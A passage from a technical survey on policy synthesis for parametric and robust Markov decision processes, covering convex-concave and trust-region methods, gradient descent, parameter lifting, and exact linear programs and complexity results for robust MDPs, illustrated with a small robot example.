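A second stage improves the first solution. It approximates each remaining sum by a single product that is accurate near the current solution, solves the resulting geometric program, rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1, and repeats.

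The tests included a protocol that sends a file over an unreliable channel, with one limit on a probability and another on an expected cost. For a version with 112,646 states and two parameters, the first stage took 479 seconds, while the exact solver Z3 had not found a solution after 90 minutes. Z3 was faster on a model of faulty logic gates with 35,122 states, taking 11 seconds compared with 106. All the tests used few parameters, and the same group later put the method's limit at about ten.

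### Splitting products into convex parts

Cubuktepe, Jansen and colleagues (2018), in *Synthesis in pMDPs*, raised that limit to thousands with the convex-concave procedure. It starts from the identity

yz = ½(y + z)² − ½(y² + z²).

The first part is convex and stays unchanged. The second is concave, so the procedure replaces it with its tangent at the current values ŷ and ẑ. The result is convex and exceeds the true product by ½(y − ŷ)² + ½(z − ẑ)². Negative products work the same way, with (y − z)² in place of (y + z)².

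For the robot, the constraint becomes

u ≥ p² − ½pu + ¼(p − p̂)² + ¼(u − û)².

The two extra squares cancel the nonconvex part and make the constraint stricter than the true one, so any solution also satisfies the true constraint. With a starting point of p̂ = 0.5 and û = 0.2, the largest allowed p is 0.657, which has a true risk of 0.325.

In a large model, it may be impossible to satisfy all of these strict constraints at once. The procedure therefore allows each constraint to be violated by some amount k and penalizes the total violation in the objective, with a weight that increases each round. If every k is zero, the solution satisfies the original constraints. If the procedure settles on a solution with some k above zero, it has to start again from another guess.

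### Linearising inside a trust region

Sequential convex programming uses a simpler approximation,

yz ≈ ŷz + ẑy − ŷẑ,

which turns the whole problem into a linear program. Each round is faster, but the error is now (y − ŷ)(z − ẑ), which can have either sign. A solution of the linear program may therefore break the true limit.

It does so for the robot. Around p = 0.5 and u = 0.2, the linearised equation is u = 0.72p − 0.16. Setting u to the permitted risk of 1/3 gives p = 0.685, but the true risk of this policy is 0.350. Linearising again at p = 0.685, with the true risk as û, gives p = 0.667.

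| Round | Linearised: p | True risk | Convex-concave: p | True risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 0.68519 | 0.34968 | 0.65747 | 0.32532 |
| 2 | 0.66683 | 0.33347 | 0.66663 | 0.33331 |

Both methods approach 2/3, but from opposite sides. The robot's true risk curves upwards as p grows and the tangent lies below it, so the linearised method always gives a p that is slightly too large. More rounds shrink the violation but don't remove it. Lowering p to 0.6666 at the end removes it and reduces the reward by less than 0.0002.

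A trust region limits how far each round can move. *Convex Optimization for Parameter Synthesis in MDPs* (Cubuktepe, Jansen and colleagues, 2021) at first lets every value and every transition probability change by at most a factor of three. If the new policy is better, the method accepts it and enlarges the region. Otherwise it keeps the old policy, shrinks the region and solves the linear program again. The robot's step from 0.5 to 0.685 is well within a factor of three, so a trust region alone would not have prevented the violation.

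### Checking every candidate

The main improvement in both the 2018 and the 2021 method is to put a probabilistic model checker inside the loop. After each round, the method keeps only the solver's parameter values. The checker computes the exact value of every state under those parameters, and the next round starts from those state values. For the robot, the method replaces the linear program's risk of 0.333 with the true risk of 0.350 before linearising again.

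Small constraint violations can accompany large errors in the values, as in the two-chain MDP that LP solvers get wrong. Without the checker, the convex-concave procedure can converge to parameters that barely violate the constraints but give a true probability that misses the threshold by a wide margin. The checker also lets the procedure stop early, because a candidate may already meet the requirement while some k is still positive. The trust-region method uses the exact value to decide whether to accept a step.

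On a maze with 590 parameters, the convex-concave procedure took 36 seconds with the checker and exceeded the 20-minute limit without it. In a drone example, the trust-region method without the checker shrank its trust region too early and returned policies that missed every threshold. The 2018 paper also reports that a general package for quadratic programs ran for 54 seconds on a protocol with only 44 states and 26 parameters and returned a solution that violated the specification.

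The trust-region method is still a local search, even though it checks each step and accepts only improvements. Its values converge because they never get worse, but that alone does not show that the limit is a local optimum, let alone the global one.

### A satellite and other tests

The largest test is a simulated satellite that must complete an orbit without hitting other objects. It can follow any of 36 natural trajectories, which need no fuel, and switch between nearby ones. A switch succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise puts the satellite on a different nearby trajectory. The satellite receives an observation only every so many steps, so its policy must use the same action probabilities in many states, and these probabilities become parameters.

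With 8,000 time steps per trajectory, the model has 10,042 parameters and 288,000 states, which the model checker reduces to 217,561 by merging equivalent ones. The trust-region method took 370 seconds and four rounds to find a policy that finishes the orbit safely with probability at least 0.995. Versions with roughly half and a quarter as many parameters took about as long.

Adding memory improved the policies found for a coarser model with 200 time steps. The method found a memoryless policy for a threshold of 0.9 in 14 seconds but none for 0.95, though one may exist. With five memory nodes, it reached 0.995 in 239 seconds. The policy with memory also needed about half the fuel and half the time of the memoryless one.

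The other methods in the comparison were particle swarm optimisation, which moves a group of trial points towards the best ones found so far, and the commercial solver Gurobi, applied directly to the nonconvex program. All had 20 minutes and 32 GB of memory:

| Model | States | Parameters | Threshold | Trust region | Convex-concave | Particle swarm | Gurobi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| File transfer | 20,999 | 2 | ≤ 0.1 | 6 s | 180 s | 2 s | 5 s |
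| Ethernet retries | 7,958 | 26 | ≤ 68.4 | none found | 37 s | unsupported | timeout |
| Maze | 1,303 | 590 | ≤ 5.3 | 7 s | 152 s | timeout | timeout |
| Drone with memory | 32,403 | 12,286 | ≥ 0.99 | 160 s | timeout | timeout | timeout |
| Satellite, 8,000 steps | 217,561 | 10,042 | ≥ 0.995 | 370 s | out of memory | timeout | timeout |

For two parameters, guessing their values is good enough. With hundreds or thousands, the trust-region method is usually the best choice by a wide margin. The exception is the Ethernet model, whose parameters set how long two stations wait before resending after a collision. The trust-region method stopped at a local optimum with an expected cost above 68.4, but the convex-concave procedure did not get stuck there. If the first method fails, a planner should therefore try another before relaxing the requirement.

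Settings matter too. Across 16 combinations of initial region size and growth rate, one satellite problem took between 109 and 463 seconds.

Each of these tests has a single threshold, which every policy must meet in the models that still contain free actions. Combining a reward target with a risk budget would require a second set of values and products, as in the 2017 experiments.

### Gradient methods

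A gradient method moves the parameters in the direction that improves the objective, without solving any convex problems. Heck, Spel and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient-Descent for Randomized Controllers under Partial Observability*, show how to compute that direction efficiently. They fix the parameters at their current numbers, solve the usual linear equations for the values, and then solve one more linear system per parameter to get its derivative. This avoids writing the reward as a formula and differentiating it, which is impractical because the formula can grow exponentially with the number of parameters. At p = 0.5, the derivative of the robot's risk is 0.72, the same slope that linearisation gave.

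The variant that worked best uses only the sign of each derivative, with some momentum from earlier steps. This suits problems in which many of the best probabilities are 0 or 1. In one refuelling problem, 570 of the 794 parameters were 0 or 1. If the search ends at a local optimum that misses the threshold, it restarts from a random point.

The gradient method beat particle swarms on every benchmark. It was often at least ten times as fast as a method based on convex quadratic programs, but it lost to that method on a rock-sampling problem. On a maze with 61,000 states and 29,749 parameters, every gradient run exceeded the two-hour limit.

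Deep reinforcement learning uses a similar idea when no exact model is available. Milosevic and Scherf show that widely used algorithms such as PPO and TRPO in effect maximise a linear approximation of the objective over occupancy measures, minus a penalty for moving too far from the current policy. The penalty acts as a soft trust region. These algorithms already use local approximations, so a nonlinear objective changes little for them. But they estimate rewards from samples, so they cannot confirm a candidate as a model checker does.

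### Relaxing and branching

A planner needs an upper bound to prove that no policy does much better. Dropping the nonlinear constraints gives one. Without its quadratic equation, the broken-sensor program is the original linear program, whose optimum is 4/3. The robot can earn 7/6, so the true optimum lies between 7/6 and 4/3.

General solvers replace each product yz with a new variable and constrain that variable with four linear inequalities. If y lies between l and h and z lies between m and n, then (y − l)(z − m) cannot be negative, so yz ≥ my + lz − lm. The other three pairs of limits give similar inequalities. The new variable then differs from yz by at most a quarter of (h − l)(n − m), so the error shrinks quickly as the solver splits the ranges.

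For the robot, we can split the range of p into parts. The linear program for each part lets the robot use different probabilities at the dock and in the corridor, as long as both lie in that part.

| Range of p | Upper bound on reward | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1/2 | 0.8 | discard, since 7/6 is possible |
| 1/2 to 5/8 | 1.071 | discard |
| 5/8 to 11/16 | 1.178 | keep |
| 11/16 to 3/4 | none | exceeds the risk limit |
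| 3/4 to 1 | none | exceeds the risk limit |

Four splits thus prove that a reward of 7/6 is within 0.012 of the optimum.

Parameter lifting applies this idea to parametric Markov chains. Each state can have its own parameter values from the current box, which leaves a problem that model checkers solve quickly. If the bound is too weak, the method splits the box, but splitting the range of each of 20 parameters once produces about a million boxes.

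*Generalized Parameter Lifting* (Heck, Quatmann and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number of splits by rewriting the chain first. In its example, a run reaches the target with probability p(1 − p)q, where p lies between 0.3 and 0.6 and q between 0.6 and 0.7. The true maximum is 0.175. If p is chosen separately at two states, it can be 0.6 at one and 0.3 at the other, which gives 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.294. Proving that the probability stays below 0.2 then requires splitting the parameter ranges into at least six boxes. If the two steps are first merged into one with probability p(1 − p), which is never above 1/4, a single box is enough.

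The experiments combine local and global search. Gradient descent finds a good value, and parameter lifting then tries to prove that no parameters in the box improve on it by more than 0.00001. For a communication protocol with 100 parameters, the rewritten chain needed one box and less than two seconds. Without the rewriting, the method exceeded the one-hour limit on a version of the protocol with five parameters. The speedup was not this large for every model, and the benchmarks included only models that at least one version of the method could solve within the limit.

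The method also handles yes-or-no parameters. In a power-management model with 16 of these and two continuous parameters, it took 0.62 seconds and used 128 boxes. Checking all 65,536 yes-or-no combinations separately took 699 seconds.

Two papers from 2026 extend these global methods. *Verification of Parametric Markov Automata under Time-bounded Reachability* applies parameter lifting to models in which events happen at random times and the target must be reached before a deadline. *PAC Approximation and DIRECT Optimization for Parametric Markov Models* uses DIRECT, a general-purpose algorithm that evaluates the centres of boxes and keeps dividing the most promising boxes.

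## Can a problem that looks nonlinear still have an exact linear program?

A CMDP looks nonlinear when its unknowns are action probabilities, but a change of variables turns it into a linear program. A harder case is the robust MDP, in which the planner knows only that the transition probabilities or rewards lie in given sets, and judges each policy by its worst case. The natural inequalities for this problem are not even convex, but in October 2026 Zhong and Ye published an exact linear program for a large class of robust MDPs. To their knowledge, it is the first of polynomial size for a fixed discount factor.

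### Uncertainty sets

Suppose the dock-and-corridor robot has no risk budget for now, and its "go" action takes it to the corridor with an unknown probability between 1/2 and 1 and otherwise leaves it at the dock. The uncertainty set U(s, a) contains every distribution over next states that action a might produce in state s. We can imagine an adversary who picks the worst distribution in this set.

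A model is state-action rectangular if the adversary can choose from each set independently of the others. A parametric MDP can instead use the same unknown number in many transitions. Suilen and Pérez (2026) explain in *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* that rectangular sets make the worst case more pessimistic, because they ignore links between probabilities, but much easier to compute.

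The best worst-case values satisfy the robust Bellman equation

v(s) = max_a min_{p ∈ U(s,a)} [ r(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ p(s′) v(s′) ] for every state s,

and some deterministic stationary policy achieves them. For the robot, the adversary always picks 1/2, since the corridor is worth more than the dock. The best policy is still to go and drive fast, but it now earns only 6/5 from the dock, compared with 2 when "go" always works.

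### Why the inequalities are not convex

For an ordinary MDP, we minimised the sum of the values subject to one linear inequality per state and action. The same step here gives

v(s) ≥ min_{p ∈ U(s,a)} [ r(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ p(s′) v(s′) ] for every state s and action a.

The smallest solution is still the correct one. But an inequality of this form holds if at least one p in the set satisfies it, so p becomes a second unknown, multiplied by v.

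Suppose a truck takes a robot from a depot to site A or site B, and the planner knows nothing about the probabilities. All rewards are zero, and a robot at either site stays there. With γ = 1/2, the inequality for the depot is v(depot) ≥ ½ min(v(A), v(B)), and the inequalities for the two sites reduce to v(A) ≥ 0 and v(B) ≥ 0.

| Point | v(A) | v(B) | v(depot) | Smallest v(depot) allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
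| First | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Midpoint | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

The first two points satisfy every inequality but their midpoint does not, so the region is not convex. The dock-and-corridor robot avoids this problem only because the adversary's best choice never changes, whereas here that choice depends on which site is worth less.

Reversing the inequalities works for one fixed deterministic policy. We maximise the sum of the values while requiring v(s) to be at most r + γ Σ p(s′) v(s′) for every p in the set of the chosen action. These inequalities are linear in v, and linear programming duality lets us replace the infinitely many inequalities for each set with a few multipliers. Listing the corners of each set instead would make the program much longer. If each of 20 next states can have a probability of at most 1/10, the set has 184,756 corners.

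When the policy is also unknown, only one action's inequalities have to hold in each state. The region is then a union of polyhedra, one for each deterministic policy, and this union may not be convex. A program with a separate copy for each policy would be exact, but a problem with 20 states and two actions in each would need more than a million copies.

### A smoothed version

In his 2005 paper on robust dynamic programming, Garud Iyengar raised the problem of non-convexity and extended policy iteration to robust MDPs, so planners could solve them without a linear program. Whether another convex formulation existed remained open.

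In 2025, Julien Grand-Clément and Marek Petrik found one for a slightly different problem, in which an entropy term smooths the worst case. For the depot, a term of weight τ changes the adversary's minimum from ½ min(v(A), v(B)) to

−τ log( e^(−v(A)/2τ) + e^(−v(B)/2τ) ),

which is at most τ log 2 lower. If the unknowns are x = e^(−v/τ) for each state, the inequality for the depot becomes

x(depot) ≤ √x(A) + √x(B).

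This region is convex because the square root is concave. But the result is only approximate, and a small τ leads to extreme numbers. With τ = 0.01, a state with value 10 has x = e^(−1000), which is too small for ordinary floating-point arithmetic. Zhong and Ye tried to remove the approximation.

### A linear program that runs an algorithm

Their linear program reproduces robust policy iteration, which evaluates each policy by its worst case. It does not describe the robust Bellman inequalities.

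This works because the number of repetitions has a bound that depends only on the discount factor and the numbers of states and actions. Suppose the worst action the current policy uses falls short of the best one by g, measured at the optimal values. The policy's largest error over all states is then between g and g/(1 − γ). Each update multiplies this error by at most γ, so after T updates it is below g/2, where T is the smallest whole number with γ^T < (1 − γ)/2. Any policy that uses the bad action has an error of at least g, so no policy from then on uses it.

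Every T updates therefore permanently eliminate at least one action. With S states and A state-action pairs, at most A − S actions are suboptimal, so (A − S)T updates are enough. The robot has S = 2, A = 4 and T = 3, which gives at most six updates.

The linear program contains AT + 1 copies of the policy-iteration step, numbered from 0. Each copy optimises several things in order:

1. Maximise the sum of the values v(s), subject to v(s) ≤ t(s, a) + 2V(1 − π(a | s)). Here t(s, a) is at most the worst-case value of taking action a, and V is larger than any possible value. The limit has force only for the action that the policy uses.
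2. Maximise the sum of the t(s, a), so that each equals the worst-case value of its action.
3. Minimise the sum of new variables w(s), each at least as large as every t(s, a) in its state. Each w(s) is then the value of the best action.
4. Minimise the sum of markers z(s, a) between 0 and 1, where z(s, a) ≥ 1 − (w(s) − t(s, a))/ε. If ε is no larger than any positive gap that can occur, z is 1 for the best actions and 0 for the rest.
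5. Choose action probabilities for the next copy that add up to 1 in each state and are at most z(s, a), preferring the marked action that comes first in a fixed list.

Suppose the robot's first policy is to wait at the dock and drive slowly in the corridor:

| | Wait | Go | Slow | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy 0: policy | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Copy 0: t | 0 | 1/4 | 1 | 3 |
| Copy 0: z | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
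| Copy 1: policy | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Copy 1: t | 3/5 | 6/5 | 8/5 | 18/5 |
| Copy 1: z | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The policy is optimal from copy 1 onwards, and the remaining copies repeat it.

A linear program has only one objective, so Zhong and Ye add up these objectives with weights that are powers of a large number W. The earliest objective gets the highest power, and W is so large that no gain in later objectives can make up for a loss in an earlier one. The first constraint in the list is the same kind of on-off constraint as in the mixed-integer program for deterministic policies, where a solver has to branch to find the zeros and ones. Here the earlier objectives have already fixed them, so the program needs no integer variables.

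There is no next policy to choose in the last copy. Instead, a final set of action probabilities can take any values that sum to 1 in each state and are zero for unmarked actions. These probabilities do not appear in the objective. The linear program's optimal solutions therefore contain the exact robust values and every stationary policy that is optimal from all states, including randomised ones.

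### What the program is good for

The program has on the order of A × N × T variables and constraints, where N counts the states, the state-action pairs, and the variables and constraints that describe the uncertainty sets. For a fixed discount factor T is a constant, so the size is polynomial. The constant can be large:

| Discount factor | T | Copies for 20 states with two actions each |
|---|---|---|
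| 0.5 | 3 | 121 |
| 0.9 | 29 | 1,161 |
| 0.99 | 528 | 21,121 |

Even the two-state robot needs 13 copies and, with a simple description of its uncertainty, 377 variables. The weights are a worse obstacle in practice. The robot's program combines 64 objectives, so the largest weight is W⁶³. Even if W were 10, the weights would span 63 orders of magnitude, while most solvers work with about 16 digits. Running robust policy iteration directly is a better choice for a planner.

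For common uncertainty sets, the adversary's problem can be solved without a general LP solver. If each probability has its own lower and upper bound, it can be solved by sorting the next states by value and moving as much probability as allowed to the worst ones. With this method, Zhong and Ye bound the number of operations of robust policy iteration at fixed discount by a constant times (A − S + 1)(S⁴ + AS), where S is the number of states and A is the total number of actions across them. With 20 states and two actions in each, that is about 3.4 million times the constant. If the uncertainty set weights each movement of probability by the pair of states involved, as Wasserstein sets do, S⁷ replaces S⁴ and the figure rises to about 27 billion.

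The linear program is mainly useful for theory, because it extends results about linear programming to robust MDPs. It also shows that a problem whose Bellman inequalities define a non-convex set can still have an exact linear program, as long as the program can use other variables.

### When the optimum is irrational

The method fails if the adversary's choices for different actions in the same state can depend on each other, which makes the model only state-rectangular. The agent may then need to randomise, because the adversary picks the probabilities for all of a state's actions together, before seeing which action the agent draws. Grand-Clément relates state-rectangular models to games in which both players move at once, and state-action rectangular models to games in which they take turns.

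Zhong and Ye prove with a three-state example that no exact linear program with rational coefficients can exist in general. One state is worth 0 and another is worth 2, and the robot never leaves either. In the third state, the start, the robot chooses between actions a and b. The discount factor is 1/2, no action at the start has a reward, and the adversary can choose either of these rows or any mixture of them:

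| Adversary's choice | a leads to | b leads to |
|---|---|---|
| First | the state worth 0 | the state worth 2 |
| Second | the state worth 2 | the start |

Let x be the value of the start and z the probability of a. The first choice gives the robot 1 − z and the second gives z + (1 − z)x/2. The robot does best by making the two equal, which gives z = (2 − x)/(4 − x) and x = 2/(4 − x). The solution is x = 2 − √2, or about 0.59, with z = √2 − 1, or about 0.41. No other policy is optimal. As with the broken sensor, a linear program with rational coefficients cannot have these numbers as its only optimum, though a convex program with curved constraints could.

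Suilen and Pérez show that deciding whether some policy guarantees a given reward is in PSPACE for these models. For state-action rectangular sets, the problem is in NP, because a deterministic policy is a short proof that a linear program can check. Combining their result with those of October 2026 improves the bound for state-rectangular sets to the counting hierarchy, because the problem can be written as an existential–universal sentence about real numbers: "there is a policy such that, for all permitted probabilities, the reward is achieved."

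### Discount factors close to 1

Zhong and Ye's program is also too large if the discount factor is part of the input and can be very close to 1. Writing down γ = 1 − 2⁻⁵⁰ takes only about 50 binary digits, but T is then about 4 × 10¹⁶.

This looked hard to avoid because of two-player games. In a parity game, the players move a token around a finite network whose nodes have whole-number priorities. One player wins if the highest priority that occurs infinitely often is even, and the other wins if it is odd. Researchers have known since 2017 how to solve parity games in quasipolynomial time, which is slightly more than polynomial.

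Parity games translate into games with discounted payoffs, and Suilen and Pérez translated those into robust MDPs. They gave each of the opponent's nodes a single action and let the adversary choose where it leads. Zhong and Ye concluded that a polynomial-size program covering all discount factors would also solve parity games in polynomial time, provided it can be built and read in polynomial time. They took this as a sign that such a program would be hard to find, because nobody had found a polynomial-time algorithm for parity games in decades.

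Earlier work had made partial progress on related games. In a turn-based or perfect-information stochastic game, two players take turns and chance can also affect the moves. Hansen, Miltersen and Zwick (2010) solved these for a fixed discount factor in *Strategy iteration is strongly polynomial for 2-player turn-based stochastic games*. In *Reducing Stochastic Games to Semidefinite Program Feasibility*, Bodirsky, Loho and Skomra (2024) translated parity games and several kinds of stochastic game into semidefinite programs, which are convex programs that require a matrix of unknowns to have no negative eigenvalues. Zwick (2026) was still improving a subexponential bound in July, in *Improved subexponential analysis of the Random-Action-Removal algorithm*. That October, the *OpenAI Math Collection* included quasipolynomial algorithms for stochastic games.

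### What the results of November 2026 change

When Zhong and Ye wrote, it was still unknown whether linear programming has a strongly polynomial algorithm and whether parity games have a polynomial-time algorithm. OpenAI's results of 24 November are relevant to both questions.

A strongly polynomial algorithm for all robust MDPs would give one for linear programming, because a robust MDP with one state and one action can encode any bounded linear program. Let the action return to the same state with reward c·x/2, where the adversary chooses x from a polyhedron. With γ = 1/2, the robust value is the minimum of c·x. Zhong and Ye also state the converse for a fixed discount factor. Their program takes strongly polynomial time to build, so a strongly polynomial LP algorithm would solve these robust MDPs in strongly polynomial time. OpenAI's LP algorithm meets this requirement. It can also be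 used inside robust policy iteration, to evaluate each policy and compute each of the adversary's choices, without building the large program.

On the second problem, Kalai lists a polynomial-time algorithm for finding optimal strategies in zero-sum stochastic games with perfect information. *On the Complexity of Stationary Nash Equilibria* (2025) cites Andersson and Miltersen's proof that solving these games is polynomial-time equivalent to solving simple stochastic games, in which one player tries to reach a target and the other tries to prevent it. In *A Direct Reduction from Stochastic Parity Games to Simple Stochastic Games*, Berthon, Katoen and Zhou reduce a generalisation of parity games to simple stochastic games in polynomial time. Together, these results show that parity games can be solved in polynomial time.

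| Consequence | Basis |
|---|---|
| Perfect-information stochastic games take polynomial time | Stated by Kalai |
| Robust MDPs take strongly polynomial time at a fixed discount factor | Follows from Zhong and Ye and OpenAI's LP algorithm |
| Parity games take polynomial time | Follows from the games algorithm and the translations |
| Robust MDPs take polynomial time for all discount factors, if the input lists the corners of each uncertainty set | Follows from the games algorithm, with corners as the adversary's moves |
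| The same, if inequalities describe the sets | Does not follow, as there may be exponentially many corners |

The results in the table cover state-action rectangular robust MDPs only, and the irrational example stands regardless of any new algorithm.

The games algorithm also makes it easier to meet the demand for a linear program. Once we can solve a problem with rational answers in polynomial time, we can write a linear program whose only feasible point is the solution. Such a program is exact and small, but useless because we have to solve the problem before we can write it. In Zhong and Ye's program, the coefficients come from the input and the LP solver finds the policy. The November results do not provide this kind of program for discount factors close to 1.

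### Adding a budget

In a robust CMDP, a policy must stay within its budgets under every permitted model, and the aim is to maximise its worst-case reward. If only the costs are uncertain, the policy's visit frequencies for states and actions are the same under every model, and duality keeps the problem linear, as it did for the delays in the robot swarm. This argument does not carry over to uncertain transitions, because the visit frequencies then depend on the model.

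They also create a conflict between reward and risk. Suppose the robot with the unreliable "go" action again has a risk budget of 1/3. Its reward is lowest when "go" works half the time, but its risk is highest when "go" always works. It must therefore limit fast drives as if every trip succeeded, which gives q = 1/2 as before. With that limit, it can guarantee a reward of only 4/5. If the planner knew that "go" worked exactly half the time, the robot could use q = 5/6 and earn 16/15.

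Adding the budget as a constraint to Zhong and Ye's program would not work. The program's optimal solutions contain only policies that are optimal without a budget, and the extra constraint would disrupt the run of policy iteration that the objectives reproduce.

Stationary policies may no longer be enough either. Suppose the robot cannot drive slowly and must choose between waiting and fast trips. The best stationary policy within the budget goes with probability 2/5 and guarantees 6/11, or about 0.55. A robot that waits once and then always goes has the same worst-case risk, 1/3, but guarantees 3/5. The two policies have the same visits when "go" always works, which would make them equivalent in an ordinary CMDP. Here "go" may also work only half the time, and then their visits differ.

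Duality fails for the same reason. With a multiplier of 9/5 on risk, always waiting and always going both have a penalized reward of 0, and the dual bound is 9/5 × 1/3 = 3/5. No stationary policy reaches this bound, but a robot can reach it by tossing a fair coin at the start to choose between always waiting and always going. In general, if the adversary fixes the probabilities before the toss, a mixture of policies guarantees at least the average of their guaranteed rewards, and its worst-case costs are at most the average of theirs. The achievable combinations of reward and cost then form a convex set, so duality holds for policies that may toss a coin first, provided that some policy stays strictly below every budget.

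The policy is still not easy to find, even when the right Lagrange multiplier λ is known to exist. For a given λ, the planner has to maximise the worst-case reward minus λ times the worst-case risk, and these come from two different models. The planner needs one policy that does well in both models without observing which one applies, as in planning with a hidden state.

For stationary policies and rectangular uncertainty sets described by linear inequalities, we can use a polynomial system to express whether some policy meets a reward target and all budgets. The unknowns are the action probabilities, a value function for the reward and one for each cost, and the multipliers for the adversary's choices. The problem therefore belongs to ETR. Requiring a deterministic policy makes it NP-hard, as in an ordinary CMDP. If the uncertainty can link different states, even evaluating a fixed policy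 is NP-hard, as Wolfram Wiesemann and colleagues showed in 2013.

In 2024, Toshinori Kitamura and colleagues proved that gradient methods based on Lagrange multipliers can get stuck at poor policies in robust CMDPs, because the gradients for the reward and the cost can cancel. Their alternative sets a reward target and looks for the policy that minimizes the largest violation of the target or a budget. If that violation is zero, the method raises the target, and otherwise it lowers it. For the robot that can drive slowly, any q between 3/8 and 1/2 achieves a target of 0.7 within the budget, but a target of 0.9 would require q = 5/8, which exceeds it. Bisection then converges to 0.8. They prove that about 1/ε⁴ worst-case policy evaluations, up to logarithmic factors, suffice to get within ε of the optimum.
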